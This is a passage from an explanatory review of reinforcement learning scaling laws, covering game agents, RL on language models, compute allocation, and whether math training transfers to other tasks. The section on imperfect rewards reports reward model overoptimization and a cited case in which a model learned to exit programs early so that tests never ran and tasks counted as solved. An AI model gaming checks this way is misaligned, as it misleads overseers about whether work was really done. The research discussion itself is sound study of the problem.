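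Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of law in Connect Four and Pentago. In both games, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 points per tenfold increase. When they trained every model for long enough that compute was no longer the limit, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. The two laws together give the best model size for a budget:

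N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.62

The measured sizes of the best agents followed this line. The ratings levelled off only when the agents neared perfect play, so the limit came from the game rather than the learning method. Neumann and Gros could not explain why strength grew so much faster with compute in Hex. They also found that a network's error on positions with known solutions poorly predicted how its playing strength would scale, much as Lin and colleagues found for action-prediction error in robots.

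Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings can't predict which strategy will beat which.

### Measuring performance in compute

Most tasks have no opponent. For these, Hilton and colleagues proposed "intrinsic performance", the least compute needed to train a model of any size to the same return. Suppose that training an agent to average 15 points in Starpilot takes at least 10^15 FLOP. Every agent that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, whatever its size and training time. Uneven steps in the return no longer matter, because the measure replaces each return with the minimum compute needed to reach it.

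They fitted a formula very close to one that Kaplan and colleagues had used for text:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

In this formula, I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other letters are fitted constants. After an initial period of training, the formula fitted well in Starpilot and two similar games, in a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and in a simple task of labelling handwritten digits. The best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.40 and 0.80, depending on the environment.

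Hilton and colleagues warned against relying on the exact exponents and suggested that careful tuning might bring them all close to 0.5, the value for text. The differences in the constants were too large for tuning to explain. A model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task. One reason may be that rewards in Dota 2 arrive long after the actions that earned them. When the team made the digit task depend on rewards over a longer period, it required more compute, but the exponent changed little.

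A developer can use intrinsic performance to choose a model size, but not to forecast an agent's return. The best agent that can be trained with 10^20 FLOP has an intrinsic performance of 10^20 by definition, and someone has to train it to find out what return that corresponds to.

### The price of a fixed score

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, turned the question round. They fixed a target return and asked how much data and compute an agent needs to reach it. They studied value-based methods, which train a network to estimate the future reward from each action and can learn from the same stored experience many times. The important setting is the updates-to-data ratio σ, the number of training updates for each new piece of experience. The data needed to reach the target was:

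D(σ) = D_min + (b / σ)^a

Here a and b are fitted constants, and D_min is the minimum data the agent needs, however often it reuses its experience. A higher σ saves data but generally requires more compute, and the formula quantifies this trade-off. The slower and more expensive the simulator, the higher the σ a developer would choose. The team held out the two largest budgets from one fit and the most extreme values of σ from others, and reports that the predictions extrapolated reliably. However, the models were small, and σ covered only about a sixteenfold range.

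*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) added a term for model size to the formula. Across four simulated control tasks, the formula's predictions of the data required were off by an average of 10.0 percent for the settings used in the fit and 18.0 percent for settings outside their range. Increasing both model size and σ worked best. On average, agents needed 11 percent more data when only model size increased and 26 percent more when only σ did. The fitted constants varied between tasks, so a developer would need to refit them for each new task.

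They also found that using a large batch of experience for each update hurt small networks but not large ones. A value network learns partly from its own estimates of what will happen next. A small network's estimates are poor, so training it on a large batch fits it more closely to bad targets. Researchers who use the same batch size for every network may therefore conclude that one network size is better when the batch size merely suits it.

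### Two stages of fitting

Zheng and colleagues pose three questions about a large run, covering performance, allocation and training settings, and try to answer all of them. They used A2C, an actor-critic method in which a network learns both to choose actions and to estimate the expected reward. They tested it in two environments, Starpilot and Craftax, a much harder survival game with elements of the dungeon game NetHack. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report in *Craftax* that the game requires exploration, long-term planning and memory, and that existing methods made no material progress on it when they released it.

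In the first stage, the DeepMind team looked for the best batch size and learning rate at seven compute budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP. At each budget, it tried 49 combinations of the two on four model sizes. Luck has a large effect on RL runs, so the best combination in one set of runs may not be the best in another. The team therefore repeatedly resampled its runs, recorded the best combination each time, and fitted power laws to all the recorded combinations. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in Starpilot and 1.8 in Craftax, while the best learning rate changed much less.

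They tested these laws by fitting them at budgets up to 10^16 FLOP and predicting the best settings for 10^17. In Starpilot, the predicted settings gave a return of 32.0, against 32.3 for the best combination in the search. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8. The predicted settings did slightly worse, but using them would spare a developer from running the whole search at the larger budget.

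In the second stage, the team used the predicted settings to repeat, for games, the fixed-compute experiment that Hoffmann and colleagues had run on text, training each model size ten times. They measured size as M, the compute spent on each frame (one observation of the game), so total compute is C = M × D for D frames. Between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, the best M grew as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. At these rates, the best use of ten times the compute is a model about 2.7 times larger, trained on about 3.7 times as many frames.

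The forecast of the best model size for 10^18 FLOP was 3 percent too high in Craftax and 31 percent too high in Starpilot. The larger error hardly affected performance, because the Starpilot model of the predicted size had a rating of 1,103, against 1,111 for the best size. Both exponents are a little below the 0.46 to 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. This gives some support to the idea that careful tuning brings the exponents for different fields closer together, though two games are too few to settle it.

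### An Elo rating for a single player

Starpilot and Craftax have no opponents, so the team created matches artificially:

1. Reserve 1,024 versions of the game for testing, and have every trained agent play them.
2. For each pair of agents, compare their returns on each version. The higher return wins, and equal returns count as half a win for each.
3. Turn the results into a win rate for every pair, and find the ratings that best explain all the win rates together.
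4. Subtract the rating of an agent that acts at random, so that random play has a rating of zero.

This removes the arbitrary scale of the reward. Winning by 1 point counts the same as winning by 30, so an agent that finishes a level and collects the bonus gets one win, however large the bonus.

The drawback of an Elo rating is that it has no direct meaning in the game. A developer can't tell from an Elo of 1,300 how many enemies the agent destroys or how often it reaches the end of a level. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Elo may be less useful where the rewards themselves matter. For example, a warehouse owner would want to know how many parcels a robot drops, which can't be worked out from its rating against other robots.

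### Forecasts at ten and a hundred times the compute

The Starpilot law, fitted to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, is:

Elo = 240.97 × log10(C) − 3186

At 10^17 FLOP it gives 240.97 × 17 − 3186, or about 910. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 241 points, and the expected win rate of the larger agent over the smaller is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−241/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80 percent

Doubling the compute adds about 73 points, which gives an expected win rate of 60 percent. In Craftax the slope is 224 points. Both slopes are close to the 220 points that Neumann and Gros found in their board games, though this may be a coincidence, since the slope also depends on how much luck a game involves.

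The team then compared the laws' predictions with the results of larger runs. The last column gives the expected win rate of an agent with the predicted rating against one with the actual rating, so a perfect prediction would give 50 percent.

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Predicted against actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,151 | 1,111 | 56% |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,392 | 1,312 | 61% |
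| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | 44% |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | 61% |

The forecasts at 10^18 are good, one slightly high and the other slightly low. At 10^19 both are about 80 points too high. In each game, the 10^19 run scored what the law predicts for slightly less than half that compute. The forecasts are still useful for runs a hundred times larger than any in the fit, and this is a much stricter test than any of the robot laws has passed.

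Over the last tenfold increase in budget, ratings rose less than the law predicts, especially in Craftax. With model sizes set by the law at both budgets, the Craftax rating rose by 123 points between 10^18 and 10^19 instead of the predicted 224, and the Starpilot rating rose by 210 instead of 241. The curves may be starting to flatten. The predicted size or settings may also have been wrong for the largest run, since the team trained only one model size at 10^19. Zheng and colleagues present that run as a demonstration of how a developer would use the laws, and the 10^18 run as the main test.

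The tests at 10^18 were also not quite blind. The team rated the agents from all budgets up to 10^18 in one league, so the ratings used in the fit depended partly on matches against the agents held out for the test. The effect should be small if a single number describes each agent's ability well, but a strict forecast would require rating the smaller agents first.

For comparison, the team fitted log-linear laws to the mean return. In Starpilot, the law fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated worse than Elo. In Craftax, it did not fit the smaller runs, and its error at 10^18 was very large. This is good evidence for using Elo rather than fitting a straight line to the returns. A more flexible curve might have done better, and Hilton and colleagues mention one option, "broken" power laws, whose slope can change.

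### A record that took 135 billion frames

The largest Craftax run scored 54.0 percent on the benchmark, up from the previous best published result of 20.6 percent. It used 135 billion frames, about 34 times the 4 billion used by the earlier agent. The record therefore shows how well a simple method can perform when its compute budget is divided well, but it isn't evidence that the method learns more from each frame. Zheng and colleagues say they chose to optimise for compute efficiency rather than data efficiency.

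That choice makes sense only where experience is very easy to collect. A physical robot making ten decisions a second would need more than 400 years to make 135 billion. The scaling laws of Rybkin and colleagues are more relevant to a robot that has to learn in the real world, because they account for how hard data is to collect.

### When the smaller model wins

Craftax also produced a result that doesn't fit the overall trend. The larger of two models did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller did better at 3 × 10^14, and the larger did better again at 10^15. A developer who had compared only the first two budgets would have concluded that smaller models are better when more compute is available.

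Zheng and colleagues trace this to a rule of the game. On most levels, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level the door is already open, but it is hard to reach because it lies in the middle of a mountain, so the agent learns to fight before it learns to reach the door. Reaching the door earns more reward, and once the agent learns to do it, it stops fighting on the way. At this point it is replacing one skill with another, so it doesn't need a larger network to hold both. The smaller model has the advantage because it uses less compute per frame and can train on more frames with the same total compute.

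The success rates for individual achievements support this account. Up to 10^14 FLOP, agents of either size rarely entered the dungeon behind the door. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP, they had learned to enter it while avoiding fights. But the explanation is still a conjecture. One could test it directly by keeping the first door closed until the agent has defeated eight enemies and seeing whether the reversal disappears.

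The pattern resembles ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, describe as a cause of plateaus in reinforcement learning. It needs two conditions: learning one skill disturbs another because they share parameters, and the agent's current ability determines what data it gets. In their simplest example, an agent meets one of two situations and has to pick the right action out of two. If J1 and J2 are its chances of being right in each, the first skill changes at the rate:

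2 × J1² × (1 − J1)² − J1 × (1 − J1) × J2 × (1 − J2)

The first term is the progress from practising the first skill, and the second is the harm from learning the other one. If J1 is 0.1 and J2 is 0.5, the rate is 0.016 − 0.023, which is negative, so the weaker skill gets worse while the stronger one improves. The harm ends once the agent has mastered the stronger skill, but by then it so rarely picks the right action in the first situation that it gets almost no reward to learn from, and its overall performance stays flat for a long time. The plateaus vanished when Schaul and colleagues trained the same model on the correct answers instead of its own attempts. This is one reason to expect smoother curves from imitation or text than from reinforcement learning.

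The example matches Craftax only partly. It explains why one skill can hold back another, but it doesn't compare large and small networks, so the part about the smaller model's advantage comes from the DeepMind team.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings in the board games Checkers and Oware rose with model size and then fell for the largest models. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit. In these games, many different lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late-game positions are unusually common in the training data. The largest models became better at those positions and worse at earlier ones, which matter more for winning.

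Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws may not exist for arbitrary environments, since a reversal depends on how the rules, the rewards and the learning method interact. Their evidence comes from one algorithm and one temporary reversal, but the results from Checkers and Oware make the conclusion more plausible. In Craftax, the team could leave the 10^14 budget out of its fit because larger runs had shown that the reversal was temporary. A reversal among the largest models is harder to handle, because a law fitted to the smaller ones would not predict it.

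## Reinforcement learning on language models

Developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is easier to interpret than in a game because it is the share of problems the model gets right. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted a sigmoidal curve to that share in the early part of their training runs and used it to forecast the rest. The forecasts were accurate but reached only two to three times beyond the fitted data. Work from 2026 also uses a log-linear law, which fits much the same measurements but predicts very different gains from a large compute budget.

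### The sigmoidal curve

At each training step, the model writes several answers to each problem, 16 in most of these experiments. A checker marks every answer right or wrong, and the update makes the model more likely to write the answers that scored above the average for that problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step.

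Khatri's team, most of whom did the work at Meta, mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems called Polaris. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 steps. The formula is:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 2, the model has made 90 percent of that gain at three times C_mid, since 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, and 99 percent at ten times C_mid.

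The fit for ScaleRL, the team's standard recipe, gave A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With these constants, the first 90 percent of the gain takes about 8,000 GPU-hours and the next 9 percent takes another 20,000.

Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The sigmoidal formula approaches this one when C is much larger than C_mid, so the two differ mainly early in training. On their longest run, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 to 50,000. The sigmoidal curve gave 0.645 for both ranges. Developers have to choose where to start the fit, so this stability is a good practical reason to prefer the sigmoidal curve.

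### Forecasting the rest of a run

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. In a run on Llama-4 Scout, a larger model made up of 16 expert networks, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and continued to 45,000. They also fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a series of smaller runs, then continued those runs to 16,000. The later measurements followed the predicted curves closely.

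The 100,000-hour result is a less demanding test than its size suggests. Under the fitted constants, the model had made 93 percent of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 percent by 100,000. The pass rate could therefore rise by at most 3 percentage points, and the team's margin of error for the ceiling is 2 points. A forecast of no further improvement would have been nearly right. The Scout forecast is a stricter test because it covers almost three times the compute and a rise of up to 6 points.

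In Starpilot and Craftax, Zheng and colleagues fitted small runs and predicted separate runs with 10 and 100 times the compute. Khatri's team instead predicted the later part of a run they had already started, so a developer has to complete the first half of a run to forecast the second. Khatri's formula also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so it can't be used to predict how well a larger model would do.

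The curve is still useful for choosing between methods, which was the team's main aim. Researchers can compare two methods' fitted ceilings after a few thousand GPU-hours each, even if the method with the higher ceiling starts more slowly. But the comparison assumes that training stays stable. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as the length limit cut off more and more of its answers. A curve fitted to the stable part of such a run doesn't predict this, but the share of cut-off answers is a warning sign, since training usually broke down when it reached 10 to 15 percent.

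### What raised the ceiling

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. One group of processors generates the answers and another updates the model, and because they run different software, they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small rounding errors can push it in the wrong direction. Calculating the model's last layer in a 32-bit format on both groups raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

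The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also moved the ceiling. So did three changes that cost more compute:

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8B model | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 0.710 |

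Longer answers and larger batches both slow the model's learning at first, and C_mid more than quadruples. A laboratory that compared them with the standard version for 3,000 GPU-hours would reject both.

Other choices, such as how the loss is averaged over answers, how rewards are rescaled, and whether the model is penalised for writing too much, mostly changed the speed of training. Letting the processors that generate answers switch to the newest version of the model mid-answer made training much faster, because less hardware sat idle, but raised the performance ceiling only slightly.

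The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than that, however. When the team removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, nearly every version had about the same ceiling. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model, although it hurt Scout. So the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 shows the effect of 32-bit arithmetic on an early recipe that became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours. Rounding errors apparently do less harm with a more robust loss function.

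### Problems from the same source

The 1,000 test problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves forecast in-distribution performance. This follows the pretraining practice of measuring loss on held-out text from the training source.

Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, generally rose along with the fitted curve. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks like this stalled early while the in-distribution pass rate kept rising. A company watching only the curve would have kept paying for training that no longer improved the results it cared about. The evidence is mixed on whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects.

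### Straight lines

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) described "log-linear growth" during reinforcement learning in both the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt and the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts. Meta reports this growth on the training data and claims only smooth improvement on held-out problems. The post gives no coefficients in its text. It also measures training in steps instead of compute. A step takes more compute if the model's answers get longer, so the same results could look less favourable when plotted against GPU-hours.

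Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different straight line. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and measured L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level. This is a power law in the error rate, much like Lin and colleagues' law for robots, although other papers group it with the log-linear laws. The exponent k grows with model size towards a limit, K_max, and reaches half of that limit at N_0 parameters.

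With constants fitted to base models of up to 32 billion parameters (K_max = 0.152, N_0 = 17.4 billion), the exponent is 0.044 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.122 for the 72-billion one. Ten times the compute then removes about 10 percent of the smaller model's errors and 25 percent of the larger one's. Tan and colleagues left the 72-billion model out of the fit, and its measured slope came close to the prediction. The ScaleRL study doesn't attempt to forecast across model sizes in this way. However, Tan and colleagues give no formula for how E depends on N, so results from the smaller models can be used to predict how fast the largest one improves, but not the error level it starts from.

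The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models, but with a K_max of 0.07 to 0.09, against 0.13 to 0.15 for the comparable Qwen models. A developer can probably reuse the formula for another model family but would have to refit the constants.

They also tested repetition by training on smaller subsets for more passes. For a fixed total amount of training, 100 passes over the same problems led to overfitting, but up to 25 did no significant harm. One likely reason is that the model writes new answers on every pass, so a repeated problem, unlike a repeated page of text, still produces some new training data.

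### How both forms fit the same data

A sigmoidal curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. Take B = 2 and draw a straight line through the curve at half of C_mid and at twice C_mid. Between those points, the line and the curve never differ by more than 2 percent of the total gain, which is well within the noise of most training runs. Beyond them, the two separate quickly:

| Compute | Share of total gain, sigmoidal | Share of total gain, log-linear |
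|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × C_mid | 20% | 20% |
| 1 × C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% | 80% |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 110% |
| 8 × C_mid | 98% | 140% |

A good fit therefore can't show which law is right. To tell the laws apart, a run has to continue until the curve would visibly bend, and many runs stop before that. Tan and colleagues, for example, fit straight lines with an R² above 0.99 in their main text, but in their appendix they note that the curves are S-shaped on logarithmic axes and also fit them with a sigmoidal formula.

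Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-linear and sigmoidal laws directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The laws were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. In the extra 150 steps, the model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely. The model trained on both subjects levelled off, and the sigmoidal law did better on two mathematics benchmarks, one planning benchmark and the average across all benchmarks.

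Two runs that differed only in a tenth of their training problems were best fitted by different scaling laws. The first run probably hadn't reached the point where its curve bends, which must come eventually because a score can't follow a log-linear law past 100 percent.

Unlike the two earlier studies, this one also included forecasts for benchmarks outside the training data. The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. Single benchmarks were also more erratic than their average. Forecasts of performance on one particular job, such as fixing bugs, are therefore likely to have larger errors than the mathematics curves suggest.

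Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why the curves have these shapes. They treat an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and suppose that after some initial training only the choice still improves. Let u be the probability of choosing a strategy that works. In the simplest case, u grows at a rate proportional to:

u² × (1 − u)²

Progress is slow when u is small, because the model rarely succeeds and gets little reward to learn from, and when u is close to 1, because few failures are left to correct. It is fastest at u = 0.5, about 28 times as fast as at u = 0.05. The same expression appears in Schaul and colleagues' example of an agent learning a single skill.

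The paper proves that both laws approximate this process with errors below 1 percent as long as u changes by no more than about 0.3. The proof assumes that the model trains on a single problem and that what it learns there helps on the test. It explains why simple curves fit so well, but it doesn't justify extrapolating either law far, because the approximation is only guaranteed locally.

### How to spend the budget

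Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a budget once a developer has one. They measured compute by the number of answers the model writes in training:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of answers to each problem and M is the number of updates. In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours, a sigmoidal curve was fitted to the score for each value of n, and the highest curve at each budget gave the best n. The best n rose with the budget and then stopped rising. On easy problems, which the model could already solve 30 to 60 percent of the time, the best n stopped rising at 512, and runs with up to 2,048 answers to each problem did no better.

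Writing more answers per problem (a larger n) raised scores on easy problems by making the model more consistent at what it could already do, and on hard problems by helping it find rare correct answers. But the best n was lower on hard problems, because a large n uses most of the budget on problems that the model still never solves.

On the easy set, varying n changed the score by 9.2 percent and varying B_p changed it by 1.9 percent. Khatri's team, by contrast, found that the number of answers per problem hardly mattered. They tried values from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed, while the *IsoCompute Playbook* tested values from 8 to 2,048, so their range may have been too narrow to show the effect.

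The best number of answers per problem (n) also depends on the dataset and the model. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best n stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. For two other models, the best n also rose with compute, but its values were different for each. Developers can therefore use the general trend from this study, but they have to find the best n for their own setup by experiment.

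### What a unit of compute buys

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that improving a language model through reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he read the slopes off charts OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. By his estimate, the same rise from more reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the training compute. He concluded that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase roughly a millionfold to match the step from one generation of GPT models to the next.

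Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token of a text. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single mark, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information.

Laboratories could nevertheless scale up reinforcement learning very quickly at first, because they started from almost nothing. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, which according to Khatri and colleagues was 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute. Ten times as much would have raised total training compute by about a third, and another tenfold increase would have more than tripled it. Ord argues that this phase ends once the two stages use about the same amount of compute, because further growth in reinforcement learning then requires a comparable increase in the total.

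Later evidence supports him on how much compute improvement takes. With Tan and colleagues' constants, halving the errors of a 72-billion-parameter model takes nearly 300 times the compute. Gains are even more limited under the sigmoidal law, where compute beyond a few multiples of C_mid brings almost no further improvement, however much is added.

One reply is that Ord's slope comes from one model's charts, and methods have improved since. In the ScaleRL experiments, choosing a better recipe raised the ceiling by more than the gain from doubling the compute at the end of the longest run. The return also depends on the starting model. Scout overtook the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so spending more on pretraining can make reinforcement learning cheaper. Finally, a ceiling applies to one set of training problems, so a laboratory that has nearly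 reached it can look for harder ones.

Ord also worries that much of the gain comes from teaching models to think for longer, which makes every later use more expensive. Meta's results partly address this concern. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during training. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further.

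Even if these replies are right, performance does not rise steeply with more reinforcement learning compute. The replies suggest that reinforcement learning will remain worthwhile as models, methods and problems improve together, but Ord's argument is still strong against simply running the same training for a thousand times as long.

### Too much of an imperfect reward

All these curves are useful only if a higher reward means a better model. That is mostly true when a program computes the reward by comparing an answer with a known solution. For a task such as writing a helpful reply, developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies people would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training against it, a language model will learn to exploit them.

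In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, because human judgements of every version of a model would have cost too much. They used the gold model's judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model to maximise the score from one of these. The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

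They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, which measures how far training has changed the model's behaviour. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score was:

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. A simpler method, in which the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks the best, followed R(d) = d × (α − β × d). Its score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

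Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models allowed more training before the gold score peaked. A developer could therefore estimate in advance how much training a given reward model allows before that peak. A common safeguard, penalising the model for moving too far from the original, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early.

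The experiment simplifies real life by using a neural network as the gold standard, so the results measure how far a small model departs from a large one, but not how both might depart from people.

Later work has reduced the decline that the law describes and extended the law to other training methods. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and used a cautious combination of their scores to train the language model. This prevented the decline in their reinforcement learning experiments when they added a small distance penalty. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. Quality also peaked and then fell with these methods, often before the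 model had been through the data once.

Checkable rewards remove much, but not all, of the problem. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training on coding tasks to end the program early, so that the tests never ran and the task counted as solved. A pass-rate curve based on the same tests would show this as progress. ScaleRL's mathematics curves are less exposed because the checker compares final answers, but its coding curve depends on tests of this kind.

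## Whether reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with other tasks

The curves in the last section mostly describe performance on problems like the ones a model trained on. A company that trains its model on mathematics usually hopes the model will also get better at coding, planning and other work. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it more likely to use those it already had. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported that training two models on the same mathematics problems made one better and the other worse at many other tasks. No published law appears to predict which will happen.

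### Solving more problems or solving them more often

Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N sampled attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, Pass@N is the average over all the problems of:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts on average has a 1 percent chance of counting as solved under Pass@1, but a more than 99.9 percent chance under Pass@1024. Researchers therefore use Pass@N with a large N to estimate coverage, the range of problems a model can solve at all. If reinforcement learning taught new reasoning, coverage should grow.

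Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning reduced the range of problems that models could solve when given many attempts. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, with 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems before training than after. The range of solvable problems also narrowed as training went on. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

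Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and to 5 of 6 in AIME. The reversal also appeared in coding, where a guessed program almost never passes every test. Guessing is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

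Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training does broaden coverage. Wu, Xuan and colleagues then checked the ProRL models problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), with at least 1,024 attempts at each problem. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that the original model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it never solved 175 that the original had. This supports ProRL's claim that training can bring new problems within reach, but coverage on these benchmarks shrank overall.

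For most users, the gain in reliability matters more than the lost coverage. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model succeeded in 96 percent of single attempts, up from 12 percent for the original model. The original model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts, but few people would pay for that many and check them all. Coverage matters more to a laboratory that hopes to use reinforcement learning to find solutions the original model could not.

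Training a model to imitate written solutions can raise its mathematics scores without narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of a model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, using the same dataset. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem (40.8 percent against 36.0), but imitation did better with 256 attempts (66.9 percent against 55.2).

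The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32 on GSM8K. When the models had first learned to imitate solutions, reinforcement learning only made them more consistent on problems they could already solve. ProRL started from a model trained by imitation, which may be one reason it made so few new problems solvable. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also trained base models directly on mathematics and saw coverage shrink. However, their models had finished pretraining, and they measured coverage over far more than 32 attempts.

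### The same training with opposite effects

Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. They then tested both on mathematics and on 14 benchmarks in other areas. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
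| Competition programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
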